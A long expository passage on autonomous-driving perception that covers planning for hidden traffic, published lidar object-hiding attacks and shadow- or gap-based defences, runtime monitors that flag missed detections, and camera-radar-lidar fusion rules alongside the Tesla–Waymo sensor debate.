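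The method also ignores edges where traffic drives out of view, which seem to include the far end of the vehicle's own lane, where a car stopped just beyond a crest would be. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated this case with a vehicle that aims for 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and brakes at no more than 5 metres per second squared. It needs at least 22 metres to stop from that speed, but its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15 as it approaches the crest.

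They compared three planners, with and without a stopped car over the crest:

- A planner that considered only visible objects held its speed and could not stop in time.
- The same planner with an added safety check drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. It stopped just in time for the car. On the empty road, it accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again.
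- A planner that anticipated how little it would see at the crest slowed down gradually beforehand. It could stop for the car, and the safety check never had to intervene.

Hidden traffic is a practical problem for driverless cars. Nyberg and colleagues list three Waymo collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 with road users hidden behind larger vehicles: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck and a left-turning car behind an SUV. The injuries were minor. The crash reports do not assign blame, so it is unclear whether a more cautious planner would have avoided the collisions.

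The proofs and both simulations also assume that the vehicle detects everything within its view. A car that the detector misses within view is neither a known object nor in an unseen area, so the planner does not account for it. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the area that counts as seen by a small margin. This would help with mistakes near the edge of that area, but not with a missed car 20 metres ahead in the middle of the lane.

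### Whether such a car is too timid for a city

A planner that allows for everything that could be hidden may hardly move. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes this as a challenge for set-based planning, which has to keep the car provably safe without making it so cautious that it disrupts traffic.

The problem can be severe on a street with parked cars. If a pedestrian could step out from behind any of them at 2 metres per second, one metre from the vehicle's path, the vehicle would have half a second to stop. Even if it braked fully at once, at 8 metres per second squared, it could drive no faster than 4 metres per second, or 14 km/h, along the whole street. The simulations above avoid this problem because their hidden road users are vehicles in lanes.

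Orzechowski and colleagues accept some loss of comfort and traffic flow. They argue that developers should make the car safe first and improve these later, and that slowing down is often right anyway. In another of their scenarios, a building hides the side road and the vehicle has to slow down considerably. The real junction has traffic lights, which suggests that the local authority also considered it dangerous.

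A vehicle can recover some of the lost speed by remembering what it saw, because this lets it rule out some hidden cars. If it saw 40 metres of empty side road one second before a van blocked the view, a car travelling at 15 metres per second can have covered only 15 of them and must still be at least 25 metres away. Orzechowski and colleagues did not yet use such memory, and their vehicle slowed more than necessary when a passing car blocked its view.

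*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models the situation as a game in which a hidden road user tries to cause a collision and the vehicle tries to avoid one. The game takes into account what the vehicle will see later. Since the vehicle can respond as soon as it detects the other road user, it does not have to slow down in advance for every possible move. The safety guarantee still covers the worst case.

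Another option is to weight possible hidden road users by how likely they are, which allows faster driving but gives up the guarantee. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a model to estimate this risk, using recorded traffic with artificial hidden road users added. It compares the model with a method that converts the risk into a changing speed limit.

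These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it, because even methods that guarantee safety leave out some behaviour. The bounds that Orzechowski and colleagues set exclude a driver doing twice the speed limit, and Nyberg and colleagues guarantee safety only for hidden road users who follow the rules. Bounds that let a car pass a row of parked vehicles at 30 km/h must exclude some pedestrians who could run out, a risk that human drivers also take.

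There is little evidence yet on how much such planners would slow city traffic. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations and also real-world tests of its planner at junctions with blocked views, but tests at a few junctions reveal little about a whole day of city driving.

### Hiding an object from lidar

Somebody could also hide an object deliberately. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) showed in *You Can't See Me* that a laser aimed at a lidar can make it lose genuine echoes from a chosen direction before the detector receives them. In a test with a car travelling at only about 5 km/h and starting five metres from a traffic cone, the attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of attempts. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues have since studied attacks at high speed and long distance in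 *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, so driving faster may not protect a vehicle.

Cao and colleagues also simulated the vehicle's response. When the obstacle vanished, the vehicle accelerated towards its set speed of 32 km/h instead of slowing to a stop. It could crash even when the attack covered only 40% of the drive, because the obstacle reappeared too late for the vehicle to brake.

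Newer detectors are vulnerable too. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026) simulated removal attacks in recordings of real traffic and tested nine detectors. The attacks hid the target vehicle in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the detector and the width of the slice of view attacked. These figures are somewhat inflated because a box that overlapped the vehicle too loosely also counted as a miss. A detector that combined camera images with lidar did about as badly as those that used lidar alone, even though the attack did not affect the camera.

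Detectors that combine several frames did better, but they relied heavily on the newest one. One four-frame detector already missed the vehicle in about 47% of cases when the attack had affected only the latest frame, although the three earlier frames showed the vehicle clearly. Zhang and colleagues then gave a single-frame detector a memory of which areas had been occupied. This reduced the success of removal attacks by less than five percentage points. In five of six tests of the opposite attack, which adds a fake vehicle, the memory made the detector more likely to accept the fake.

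Attackers can place ordinary objects around a parked car to hide it from a detector, without needing a laser, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*.

### Looking for the shadow or the gap

A solid object blocks laser pulses, so the ground behind it has no lidar points. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) describes software that uses this shadow to find objects the detector has missed. The software divides a thin layer near the ground into 30-centimetre cubes, in an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long ahead of the vehicle, and groups the empty cubes into shadows. It then checks along the lines from each shadow to the lidar and reports an obstacle if it finds points that belong to no detected object.

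In 7,480 recorded scenes, this method matched 98.4% of 10,426 known objects to a shadow. Its false positive rate was 11.9%, mostly from road dividers, traffic-light posts and similar objects, which are real obstacles but were not labelled. Hau and colleagues simulated an attack by deleting the object's label and leaving its lidar points in place, so the 98.4% is not a detection rate for attacks. The software took 36.5 seconds per scene, far too long for a moving car.

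Cao and colleagues tested this method against their own attack and developed two other methods. The first compares the shadows in the scene with those that the detected objects should cast, and raises an alarm if a large shadow matches none of them. The second checks for any horizontal angle wider than one degree from which no points return.

| Method | Removal attacks caught | Normal scenes passed without an alarm |
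|---|---|---|
| Shadow search (Hau and colleagues) | 0% | 100% |
| Leftover shadows (Cao and colleagues) | 91.2% | 82.5% |
| Angular gap (Cao and colleagues) | 100% | 99.98% |

The shadow search caught nothing because it needs some of the object's points, and the attack had removed them all. The check for leftover shadows gave false alarms in 17.5% of normal scenes, though only 80 were tested. At ten scans per second, that rate would average almost two false alarms a second, which is far too many for a check that makes the car brake.

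The angular check is much more practical. It takes about 8 milliseconds per scene and raises a false alarm roughly once every eight minutes. That estimate is based on only one or two alarms in 7,480 scenes, so the true rate could be quite different. The perfect detection rate is specific to this attack, which leaves a clean gap. Cao and colleagues say the check does not extend to attacks that add or shift points.

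Other attacks leave no such gap. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes jamming that fills the data with nearly random points, which software cannot tell from genuine ones by examining the points alone. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors can make objects disappear from lidar data or appear in it. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows that confuse detectors. Hau and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about their method could fill in a hidden object's shadow with fake points.

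A vehicle can respond to an unexplained gap without identifying its cause. It can mark the affected cells as unknown and plan for a possible car there, as it would for the space hidden behind a parked truck. This works equally well whether the cause is a dark car or a dirty sensor, as long as the software has not already counted the missing echoes as empty road.

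## Software that looks for missed objects

A planner that allows for hidden cars still relies on the detector to find every car in plain view. A runtime monitor, software that checks whether another component is working properly while the vehicle drives, can look for misses. One family of monitors looks for inconsistencies, such as a car that suddenly disappears from the detections. The other learns from past misses to predict new ones, usually using signals inside the detector.

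Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would be a simpler way to make it report more objects. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, examined this option for a traffic-sign detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of signs in normal images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Bringing the miss rate in rain or fog back to about 25% would have required accepting every candidate the detector proposed, however low its score.

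### From a missing track to an alarm

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues noticed that a detector's boxes around cars flickered in and out of a video (*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, 2020). If a car appears in the first and third frames, it was almost certainly there in the second. They wrote this rule and similar ones as programs of at most 60 lines, and 88% to 100% of the alarms were correct, depending on the rule. The rules also caught errors that the detector made with high confidence, which a monitor based on confidence scores would have missed.

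A rule that waits for the car to reappear is too slow for a vehicle that has to brake. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, instead check whether the object could have left the view. Their rule fits well with the matching method that Ramanagopal and colleagues used in "Failing to Learn". Together they give a check that works like this:

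1. Take the tracks from the previous frame. Suppose one of them is the stopped car from the earlier tracking example, 30 metres ahead in the middle of the image.
2. Predict where each object should be now. The car should be 28.9 metres away, and its box about 4% wider.
3. Match each predicted box to a new detection. The area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together.
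4. For each track without a match, check whether the object could have left the view. Chen and colleagues divide the image into 54 regions and treat a disappearance as normal only at the left and right sides.
5. Discard tracks that were probably wrong, such as a second track on a car that already has a match.
6. Raise an alarm for each remaining track and give its predicted position.

The stopped car can't leave the middle of the image in a tenth of a second, so the check can raise an alarm at the first missed frame, well before a tracker would delete the track. In real traffic, step 4 also has to account for blocked views, because a truck that drives between the two vehicles also makes the car vanish from mid-image.

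Chen and colleagues removed 112 objects from labelled recordings, and their monitor detected 109 of the removals and raised 10 false alarms. They then ran it on a real detector's output in five recordings and checked the alarms by hand. Of 565 alarms about lost objects, 486 (86%) were correct. They did not count the lost objects that raised no alarm, so the second test does not measure recall.

Another of their checks looks for label changes like those in the Tempe crash. The monitor matches objects between frames regardless of class, then compares their labels. It caught all 180 label changes the researchers introduced, with two false alarms.

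### Ramanagopal's candidates

Ramanagopal and colleagues focused on step 5. They treated each unmatched track as a candidate miss, then trained a classifier to separate real misses from tracking errors. The classifier uses twelve features, including the candidate's size and position and how much other tracks overlap it. The classifier, tracker and detectors were trained on video-game images, and the team tested them on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Germany.

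With the best detector, the classifier reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 means that it ranks every real miss above every false candidate. Calling every candidate a miss would have scored 0.87, because most of the candidates found by comparing frames were real misses. The score covers only these candidates, which exclude any car that never had a track. When the team added the recovered cars to the detector's output, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 84.0% to 87.5%, closing about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

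They also compared the two images from a stereo camera, which captures the scene from two slightly different positions. If the detector finds a car in the right image, the software calculates where it should appear in the left one and looks for a match there. On KITTI, the comparison over time flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, but only 493 of these were flagged by both, so using both catches considerably more than using either alone. The stereo check can also catch a car that was not detected in earlier frames, as long as the detector finds it in one of the two images.

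Some researchers write such rules in a formal language. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a tool that checks rules about objects, their positions and their timing while the system runs. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) offers a more expressive language for checking recordings afterwards. It assumes that the tracker gives each object a single, unique identity throughout. This is a strong assumption for a tool that looks for perception errors, because a car that vanishes and returns with a new identity would violate it.

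### An error that never changes

A monitor can also check whether an object's motion is physically possible. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, designed such a check to run on modest, safety-certifiable hardware. For an object moving in a straight line, it predicts the next position as

x(next) = x + v·δt + ½·a·δt²

where v is the speed, a the acceleration and δt the time between measurements. The monitor raises an alarm if the object lands farther from the prediction than measurement error allows. It also does so if the object appears to accelerate or brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to turn by more than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds.

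Suppose a car ahead is driving at a steady 20 metres per second and the system measures its position ten times a second, so it should advance 2 metres between measurements. If one measurement places it 3 metres too far ahead, it appears to jump 5 metres forward and then 1 metre back, and the check flags both steps. If every measurement places it 3 metres too far ahead, it still appears to advance 2 metres each time, so the check misses the error.

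Buerkle and colleagues tested the check by adding errors to a simulator's object list. In one test, it caught more than 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres. It could not catch permanent position errors of any size, because the object's history stayed consistent. As they introduced errors more often, the errors became more like permanent ones and the check performed worse.

A consistency check also misses an object that the detector never reports, because there is no earlier detection to contradict its absence. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method. Buerkle and colleagues leave missed objects to a separate check against lidar data. The Elantra in Philadelphia may have been such a case. The saved data do not show it as the lead vehicle until just before impact, so a consistency check on those data would have had nothing to compare.

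### Changing the image on purpose

A monitor can alter the current frame slightly, run the detector again and compare the results, without waiting for the next frame. Software testers call this a metamorphic check. They may not know the right answer for either image, but they know how the two answers should be related. If a detector finds a car left of centre, it should find the same car right of centre when the image is mirrored.

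Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) ran such checks while a vehicle was driving, using a monitor called *MARMOT*. Depending on the version, the monitor darkens the image, raises its contrast, adds noise, blurs it or mirrors it. It then scores the difference between the output for the altered image and the expected output. It raises an alarm only if the score exceeds a limit based on the largest score in the training data. The monitor also combines scores from several frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm, though this could delay the response to a sudden miss.

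On a small physical vehicle, MARMOT identified up to 65% of problems with external causes, such as fog, and all of those caused by a badly trained network. In simulation the figures were 54% and 88%. Both vehicles used a network that steers along a lane, so the results are only indirect evidence about missed objects. *TigAug* (2025) applies the same idea to a detector, which must find the same traffic lights after the software adds weather or camera effects, but it is for testing before release.

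The alteration has to be mild, because heavy artificial fog can hide a car completely, and missing a hidden car is not a detector error. More importantly, a detector that misses the car in both versions passes the check. Ayerdi and colleagues note that a system can satisfy the expected relation and still be wrong.

### Traces of an object inside the detector

A neural network can respond to an object without reporting it. Each layer of the network produces maps of numbers that are higher where a learned pattern appears in the image. Rahman and colleagues noticed that when their traffic-sign detector missed a sign, some of these maps were usually still active at the sign's position. They built a monitor that uses this activity, and believed it was the first to address missed detections in robotic vision.

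The monitor takes one map and finds the most active regions where the detector has reported nothing. For each region, it collects the highest value in each of 4,640 map channels, and a small classifier predicts whether the region contains a missed sign or is active for an unrelated reason.

At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of the alarms were correct on Belgian roads. On German roads the figure was 90.8%, although neither the detector nor the monitor had been trained on German images. In simulated fog on the Belgian images, it fell to 76.5%. These results count only the regions that the monitor examined. They exclude missed signs that produced no active region, so the monitor may have caught less than 80% of all missed signs.

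In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to detectors whose internal signals are unavailable, which matters to a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier. Their monitor also predicts individual missed objects while the vehicle drives.

### TRIM

Yatbaz and colleagues published TRIM in October 2026. It monitors CenterPoint, a lidar detector, without changing or retraining it. Earlier monitors of lidar detectors checked each frame separately, but TRIM uses a short sequence of frames because an object often becomes harder to detect over several frames, for example as a parked van gradually hides it.

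The full version reads CenterPoint's activity at three points in the network, which together have 640 channels. For each channel, it calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles over the whole map, giving 3,200 numbers per frame. The best version uses only the two earlier points, which give 1,920 numbers. A small convolutional network takes the numbers from the current frame and the three before it, spanning 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint is missing something now.

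The training labels come from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes in which people have marked the objects. A frame counts as an error if CenterPoint missed or badly misplaced a road user in the strip of road ahead, the same rule that gave the 15% miss rate cited earlier. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 scenes, chose its settings using 140 others and tested it on another 150.

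The main performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5. TRIM scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for an otherwise identical monitor that used a single frame. With both set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, TRIM raised false alarms on 75.9% of clean frames, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame monitor.

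The published rates can be converted into counts for the 6,019 test frames.

| Share of miss frames caught | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

At the 95% setting, an alarm raises the chance of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the chance to about 4%, but only about a fifth of frames have no alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe TRIM as a lightweight extra signal to combine with other evidence. Once the statistics are extracted, the temporal network takes only 0.159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

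Using several frames gives a real but small gain. TRIM scored 0.018 higher than the single-frame monitor on the same test scenes, which is more than the variation between training runs. But TRIM's score differed by even more, 0.032, between the validation and test scenes. At the default threshold, it also caught fewer misses than the single-frame monitor (66% compared with 74%), though it raised fewer false alarms.

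In other tests, the monitor worked about as well with two frames as with eight. It predicted misses half a second ahead about as accurately as it detected current ones, perhaps because a detector that is missing a car now will often still be missing it half a second later. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and therefore have higher top scores.

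If so, TRIM may partly be measuring how crowded the scene is. Its statistics cover the whole map, and a busy street affects all of it, while one missed pedestrian occupies very little of it. None of the monitors in the comparison simply counted objects or lidar points. Such a count would be easy to compute and a useful baseline, because a monitor that responds mainly to crowds would be little help when the detector misses a lone stopped car on an empty highway.

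### Higher scores on camera images

Monitors of camera detectors have done better. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines signals from four layers of the detector and learns how much weight to give each. On KITTI, the monitor's AUROC was 0.91 with one detector and 0.84 with another. On BDD100K, a larger dataset with more varied weather and light, the scores fell to 0.80 and 0.72. The drop suggests that KITTI is an easy test for these monitors as well as for detectors.

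A monitor with a better AUROC can still miss more errors at the threshold in use. With the first detector on KITTI, LFA failed to flag 21% of the frames with a missed object, while two older monitors that read only the last layer failed to flag 6%. A developer would have to compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate before choosing one.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add a second network, DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on a large collection of images without human labels. Their monitor converts the detector's internal signals and DINO's summary of the same image into two lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. It learns to make the angle small when the detector has found every person and large when the detector has missed someone.

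The detector found 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs. After the monitor rejected the images it classified as unsafe, at a setting that also rejected 5% of the good ones, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images. The monitor only flags images that the system should not trust. It does not find the people missed in them, and a vehicle still has to act in the moments those images show.

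*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should judge monitors by the wrong outputs they catch. Many monitors look for images unlike the training data, but unfamiliar images can be harmless, and detectors can also miss objects in familiar ones. The results from Zimmermann and colleagues support this argument. On ordinary photographs, three methods that look for unfamiliar images had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor.

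### Do the monitor and the detector share blind spots?

A learned monitor usually gets its input from the same sensor as the detector, often through the detector's internal signals, and is trained on similar recordings. If glare has erased a car from the image, neither can recover it, although the monitor might still learn to treat glare as a warning sign. An unusual vehicle may be clear in the image and still produce no activity that either network has learned to interpret.

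Incomplete labels can also cause a monitor to overlook missed objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a careful check of 600 KITTI images, in which the original labels lacked 41.5% of the objects. After re-annotation, 11.6% were still missing. A detector trained on such labels learns to treat some real objects as background. The monitor is then trained to accept these misses as correct, and the test counts its failure to flag them as correct too.

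Keser and Knoll found that some of LFA's apparent false alarms came from frames with unlabelled objects, and they suggest that the monitor can reveal gaps in the labels. Their two published examples are weak evidence of this because the detector had found the unlabelled objects in both, so those objects did not justify a warning that it had missed something.

Results in unfamiliar conditions fit the objection. The traffic-sign monitor became less precise in fog, when the detector was missing the most signs. The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues scored 0.93 on ordinary photographs but averaged 0.80 on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. Rejecting the unsafe weather images raised the share of people found only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, but its results show an average of 34.2%, up from 29.1%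 without the monitor.

A second model that looks at the same image may miss the same objects. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted artificial objects at random places on the road. Detectors that can search for any object named in words repeatedly missed them in certain parts of the image. For several models, an object's position mattered more than what it was. This does not show that the models all failed in the same places, so a second model could still find objects that the first missed.

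Some evidence also suggests that a monitor can learn more than its detector's error patterns. The traffic-sign monitor worked just as well in a country it had not learned from. LFA learned from images the detector had not trained on, so its examples were the kind of misses that occur on new roads. This is good practice because a detector may make fewer or different errors on its own training images. TRIM's training scenes are probably the ones CenterPoint learned from, but the share of frames with a miss was similar in those scenes (13.5%) and in the test scenes (15.3%), so reusing them may have had little effect.

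A monitor that used DINO alone and learned from the same labels reached 69.1%, well below the 84.5% for the combination. The monitors that used only the detector's signals had not learned from labelled misses, so comparing them with the combination can't show how much of the gain came from DINO and how much from the labels.

A monitor's average recall can hide this problem. Suppose a detector misses 90 ordinary cars and 10 unusual ones. A monitor that catches 80% of the ordinary cars and 10% of the unusual ones catches 73 of the 100, which looks good. But the detector will probably find many of the ordinary cars in the next frame, and a tracker can estimate their positions until then. The nine unusual cars that both the detector and the monitor missed are the dangerous ones, because the detector may keep missing them until the vehicle crashes.

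A test could count against the objection only if it concentrated on those cars. Researchers could collect cases in which a vehicle approached an obstacle and the detector never reported it before the last point at which braking would have helped. The cases should include kinds of object absent from both training sets, and people should label them using another sensor as well, so that the labels don't have the same gaps. If the monitor caught nearly as large a share of these misses as of ordinary ones, at the same false-alarm rate, the objection would be much weaker. The published tests of TRIM, LFA and the DINO-based monitor count single frames or images, so they can't settle the question.

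For now, the objection is strong enough that a learned monitor should not be the only safeguard. One alternative is to compare detectors that use different sensors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) does this with a camera and a lidar.

### Knowing that something is missing, and knowing where

The monitors also differ in how precisely they locate a miss.

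| Monitor | What it uses | What an alarm identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-object check (Chen and colleagues) | Detections over time | One object and where it vanished |
| Candidate misses (Ramanagopal and colleagues) | Tracks or stereo images | One object and its expected position |
| Traffic-sign monitor (Rahman and colleagues) | Signals inside the detector | A region of the image |
| TRIM (Yatbaz and colleagues) | Signals inside the detector over time | A miss somewhere in the strip ahead |
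| LFA (Keser and Knoll) | Signals inside the detector | A miss somewhere in the image |
| DINO-based monitor (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Signals inside the detector and a second network | A missed person somewhere in the image |

If the monitor gives a position, the planner can mark that area as unknown and continue normally when the area is well away from the vehicle's path. An alarm about the whole image could refer to a car in the lane or a pedestrian behind a fence, so the planner has to treat both alike. TRIM falls between these two types of monitor. It can't locate a missed object, but it was trained only on misses in the strip ahead, so it is meant to ignore misses elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues similarly count a missed car as hazardous only if it is within a region of interest in the image.

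The consistency checks locate missed objects best, but they need the detector to have found the object earlier or in a second view. Most of the learned monitors can respond to an object that the detector has never reported, but the recent ones do not locate it. The traffic-sign monitor does both, as long as the object produces some activity inside the detector.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) instead estimates the probability that a chosen area is empty. Ordinary detectors give no uncertainty for the space between their boxes. The paper models objects as points scattered at random, with a density that depends on the image. In the simplest model of this kind, a Poisson process, the probability that an area contains no object is e^(−n), where n is the number of objects expected there. If n is 0.02 for the lane ahead, the lane has a 98% probability of being empty. If n is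 0.5, the probability is only 61%, even though the detector may have drawn no box in either case. A planner could use that probability directly, provided the model has learned to predict objects where the detector tends to miss them.

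## When one sensor reports an obstacle and another does not

When glare hides a car from the camera, a radar may still detect it. If the radar reports a car in the lane and the camera reports nothing there, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to doubt the camera's empty object list. The vehicle still has to decide whether to brake. Some designers use a fixed rule for this, others train a neural network to combine the data, and Tesla removed the radar from its cars.

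### Any, all or weighted

Suppose that a camera misses 5% of the cars ahead and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, while a radar misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

If the vehicle acts when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses a car only when both sensors do, in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, but it also reacts to false alarms from either one. If it acts only when both report one, it misses a car whenever either sensor does, in 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of cases.

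| | Cars missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 10% | 2% |
| Act if any sensor reports | 0.5% | about 3% |
| Act only if all agree | 14.5% | 0.02% |

Under the "all" rule, the camera and radar together miss nearly three times as many obstacles as the camera alone. Ford's requirement for the highest combined camera and radar confidence before emergency braking is similar to this rule. The "any" rule causes more false alarms. If a system made ten independent decisions a second, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. A designer can use both rules in one car, for example "any" for easing off the accelerator and "all" for full braking.

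A third rule weights each sensor by how well it should be working at the moment. It uses Bayes' rule again, so each sensor's report multiplies the odds that a car is there. A radar detection multiplies them by 0.90/0.02 = 45. If the camera has a clear view and reports nothing, its factor is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. If it reports nothing in the glare of the first example, its factor is about 0.7.

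The next table gives the chance that a car is there when the radar reports one and the camera does not. It uses the earlier guesses for how likely a car was before the sensor readings.

| | Clear view | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stretch of road (0.001) | 0.2% | 3% |
| The car ahead has just swerved (0.2) | 36% | 89% |

The "any" rule would brake in all four cases and the "all" rule in none. A weighted rule could brake hard in the last case, slow down at 36% and drive on at 0.2%. However, it needs error rates for the current conditions. A car that did not detect the glare would use the clear-view error rate and calculate 36% instead of the correct 89%.

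### When one cause blinds both sensors

The 0.5% miss rate holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that in 2% of scenes something blinds both sensors, such as slush thrown up by a truck. The "any" rule then misses the car in all of those scenes and in 0.5% of the rest, or about 2.5% of scenes overall, which is five times the earlier rate. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

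Better sensors barely lower the total miss rate if they still fail in slush. Halving the camera's miss rate to 2.5% in scenes without slush lowers the total only from 2.5% to 2.2%. A third sensor that fails in the same slush can't bring the total below 2%, however well it works otherwise. Getting below 2% requires a sensor that works in slush or a way to keep slush off the sensors.

The shared cause can also be inside the car, such as a single power supply or a wrong calibration that several sensors use. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that running several copies of a system does not protect against an error in the algorithm, because every copy has it. In Tempe, all of Uber's sensors fed a single program, which kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history.

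Developers should count how often the sensors miss the same car, because multiplying their separate miss rates gives the correct joint rate only if the errors are independent. In this example, counting would give 2.5%, while multiplying would give 0.5%.

### How learned fusion can hide a disagreement

These rules need a separate report from each sensor, but many newer systems merge the sensor data before detecting objects. A network turns the camera images and the lidar points into two maps of numbers, combines the maps, and derives a single object list. An end-to-end system goes further and derives the car's path directly.

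During training, the network learns how much to rely on each sensor in different kinds of scene. If the lidar data contain a car and the image does not, the car's pattern in the combined map may be weaker than usual, and the network either reports a car or doesn't. Its output looks the same as when both sensors agree, so the planner receives no sign that they disagreed.

The lidar attacks in *ATLAS*, described earlier, test this with one failed sensor. The detector that combined camera and lidar did about as badly as the lidar-only ones, although its camera images were intact. *ATLAS* tested only one detector of this type, so other designs may do better, but a working camera evidently doesn't guarantee that a fused detector will use its images. With a separate camera detector, the car could have appeared in the camera detections but not the lidar detections.

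Waymo also uses learned models to combine its sensors, but it warns against relying on a single network. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a system that goes straight from pixels to steering risks "black box failures", because people can hardly tell how it reached a decision. Waymo has added a separate AI-based safety system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a path that risks a collision. The post doesn't explain whether this system detects obstacles independently. If it used the same object data as the planner, it would also miss any car missing from that data.

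### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In August 2025, Elon Musk replied to a comment by the head of Uber on X, asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" In the post, quoted by Teslarati, he argued that this ambiguity increases risk and said Tesla turned off its radars "to increase safety". Musk had made much the same argument in April 2021, shortly before Tesla began removing radar, when he also said that cameras are far more precise.

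Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave another reason at a conference in January 2026. New India Abroad quotes Elluswamy as saying that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras already capture enough information and the hard part is extracting it.

Waymo takes the opposite view, writing that cameras "aren't enough" for safe driverless service at scale. It says lidar adds precise geometry, while radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera. In a February post about its newest vehicles, Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar maintain perception when a camera's view is limited. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard engineering, called them "an additional safety net" in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported.

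Musk has a point about badly combined sensors. In the example above, adding a radar makes the car miss more obstacles under the "all" rule and brake unnecessarily more often under the "any" rule. The radars Tesla removed were also an older type, and a car that often braked for overpasses might well be safer without its radar.

The weighted rule uses both readings instead of relying on one sensor alone, and a car with three sensors can follow the majority. The example could also include a lidar that misses 5% of cars and raises false alarms in 1% of empty scenes. If the sensors' errors are independent, a car that acts when at least two of the three report an obstacle misses 1.2% of cars and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, compared with 5% and 1% for the camera alone.

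Removing a sensor also doesn't correct the remaining sensor's errors. In the two-sensor example, the radar reports nine out of ten cars that the camera misses. Without the radar, the camera still misses those cars, and the vehicle no longer has the conflicting reports that could have warned it of the misses.

Elluswamy's argument is strongest when the camera image shows the obstacle but the software fails to use that information, as in the Philadelphia crash. The argument fails if glare, fog or dust hides the obstacle from the camera. NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in those conditions.

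Neither company has published a test of the same car and software with and without the extra sensors, which would settle the matter. Musk gives no crash figures in his post. He also claims that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways because of conflicting sensors. Futurism corrected this at the time, noting that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024. By February 2026, Waymo was reporting driverless miles on a growing network of freeways. Waymo's 200 million miles are good evidence that a car with three kinds of sensor can drive without a person, but they can't show that a car with only cameras couldn't.

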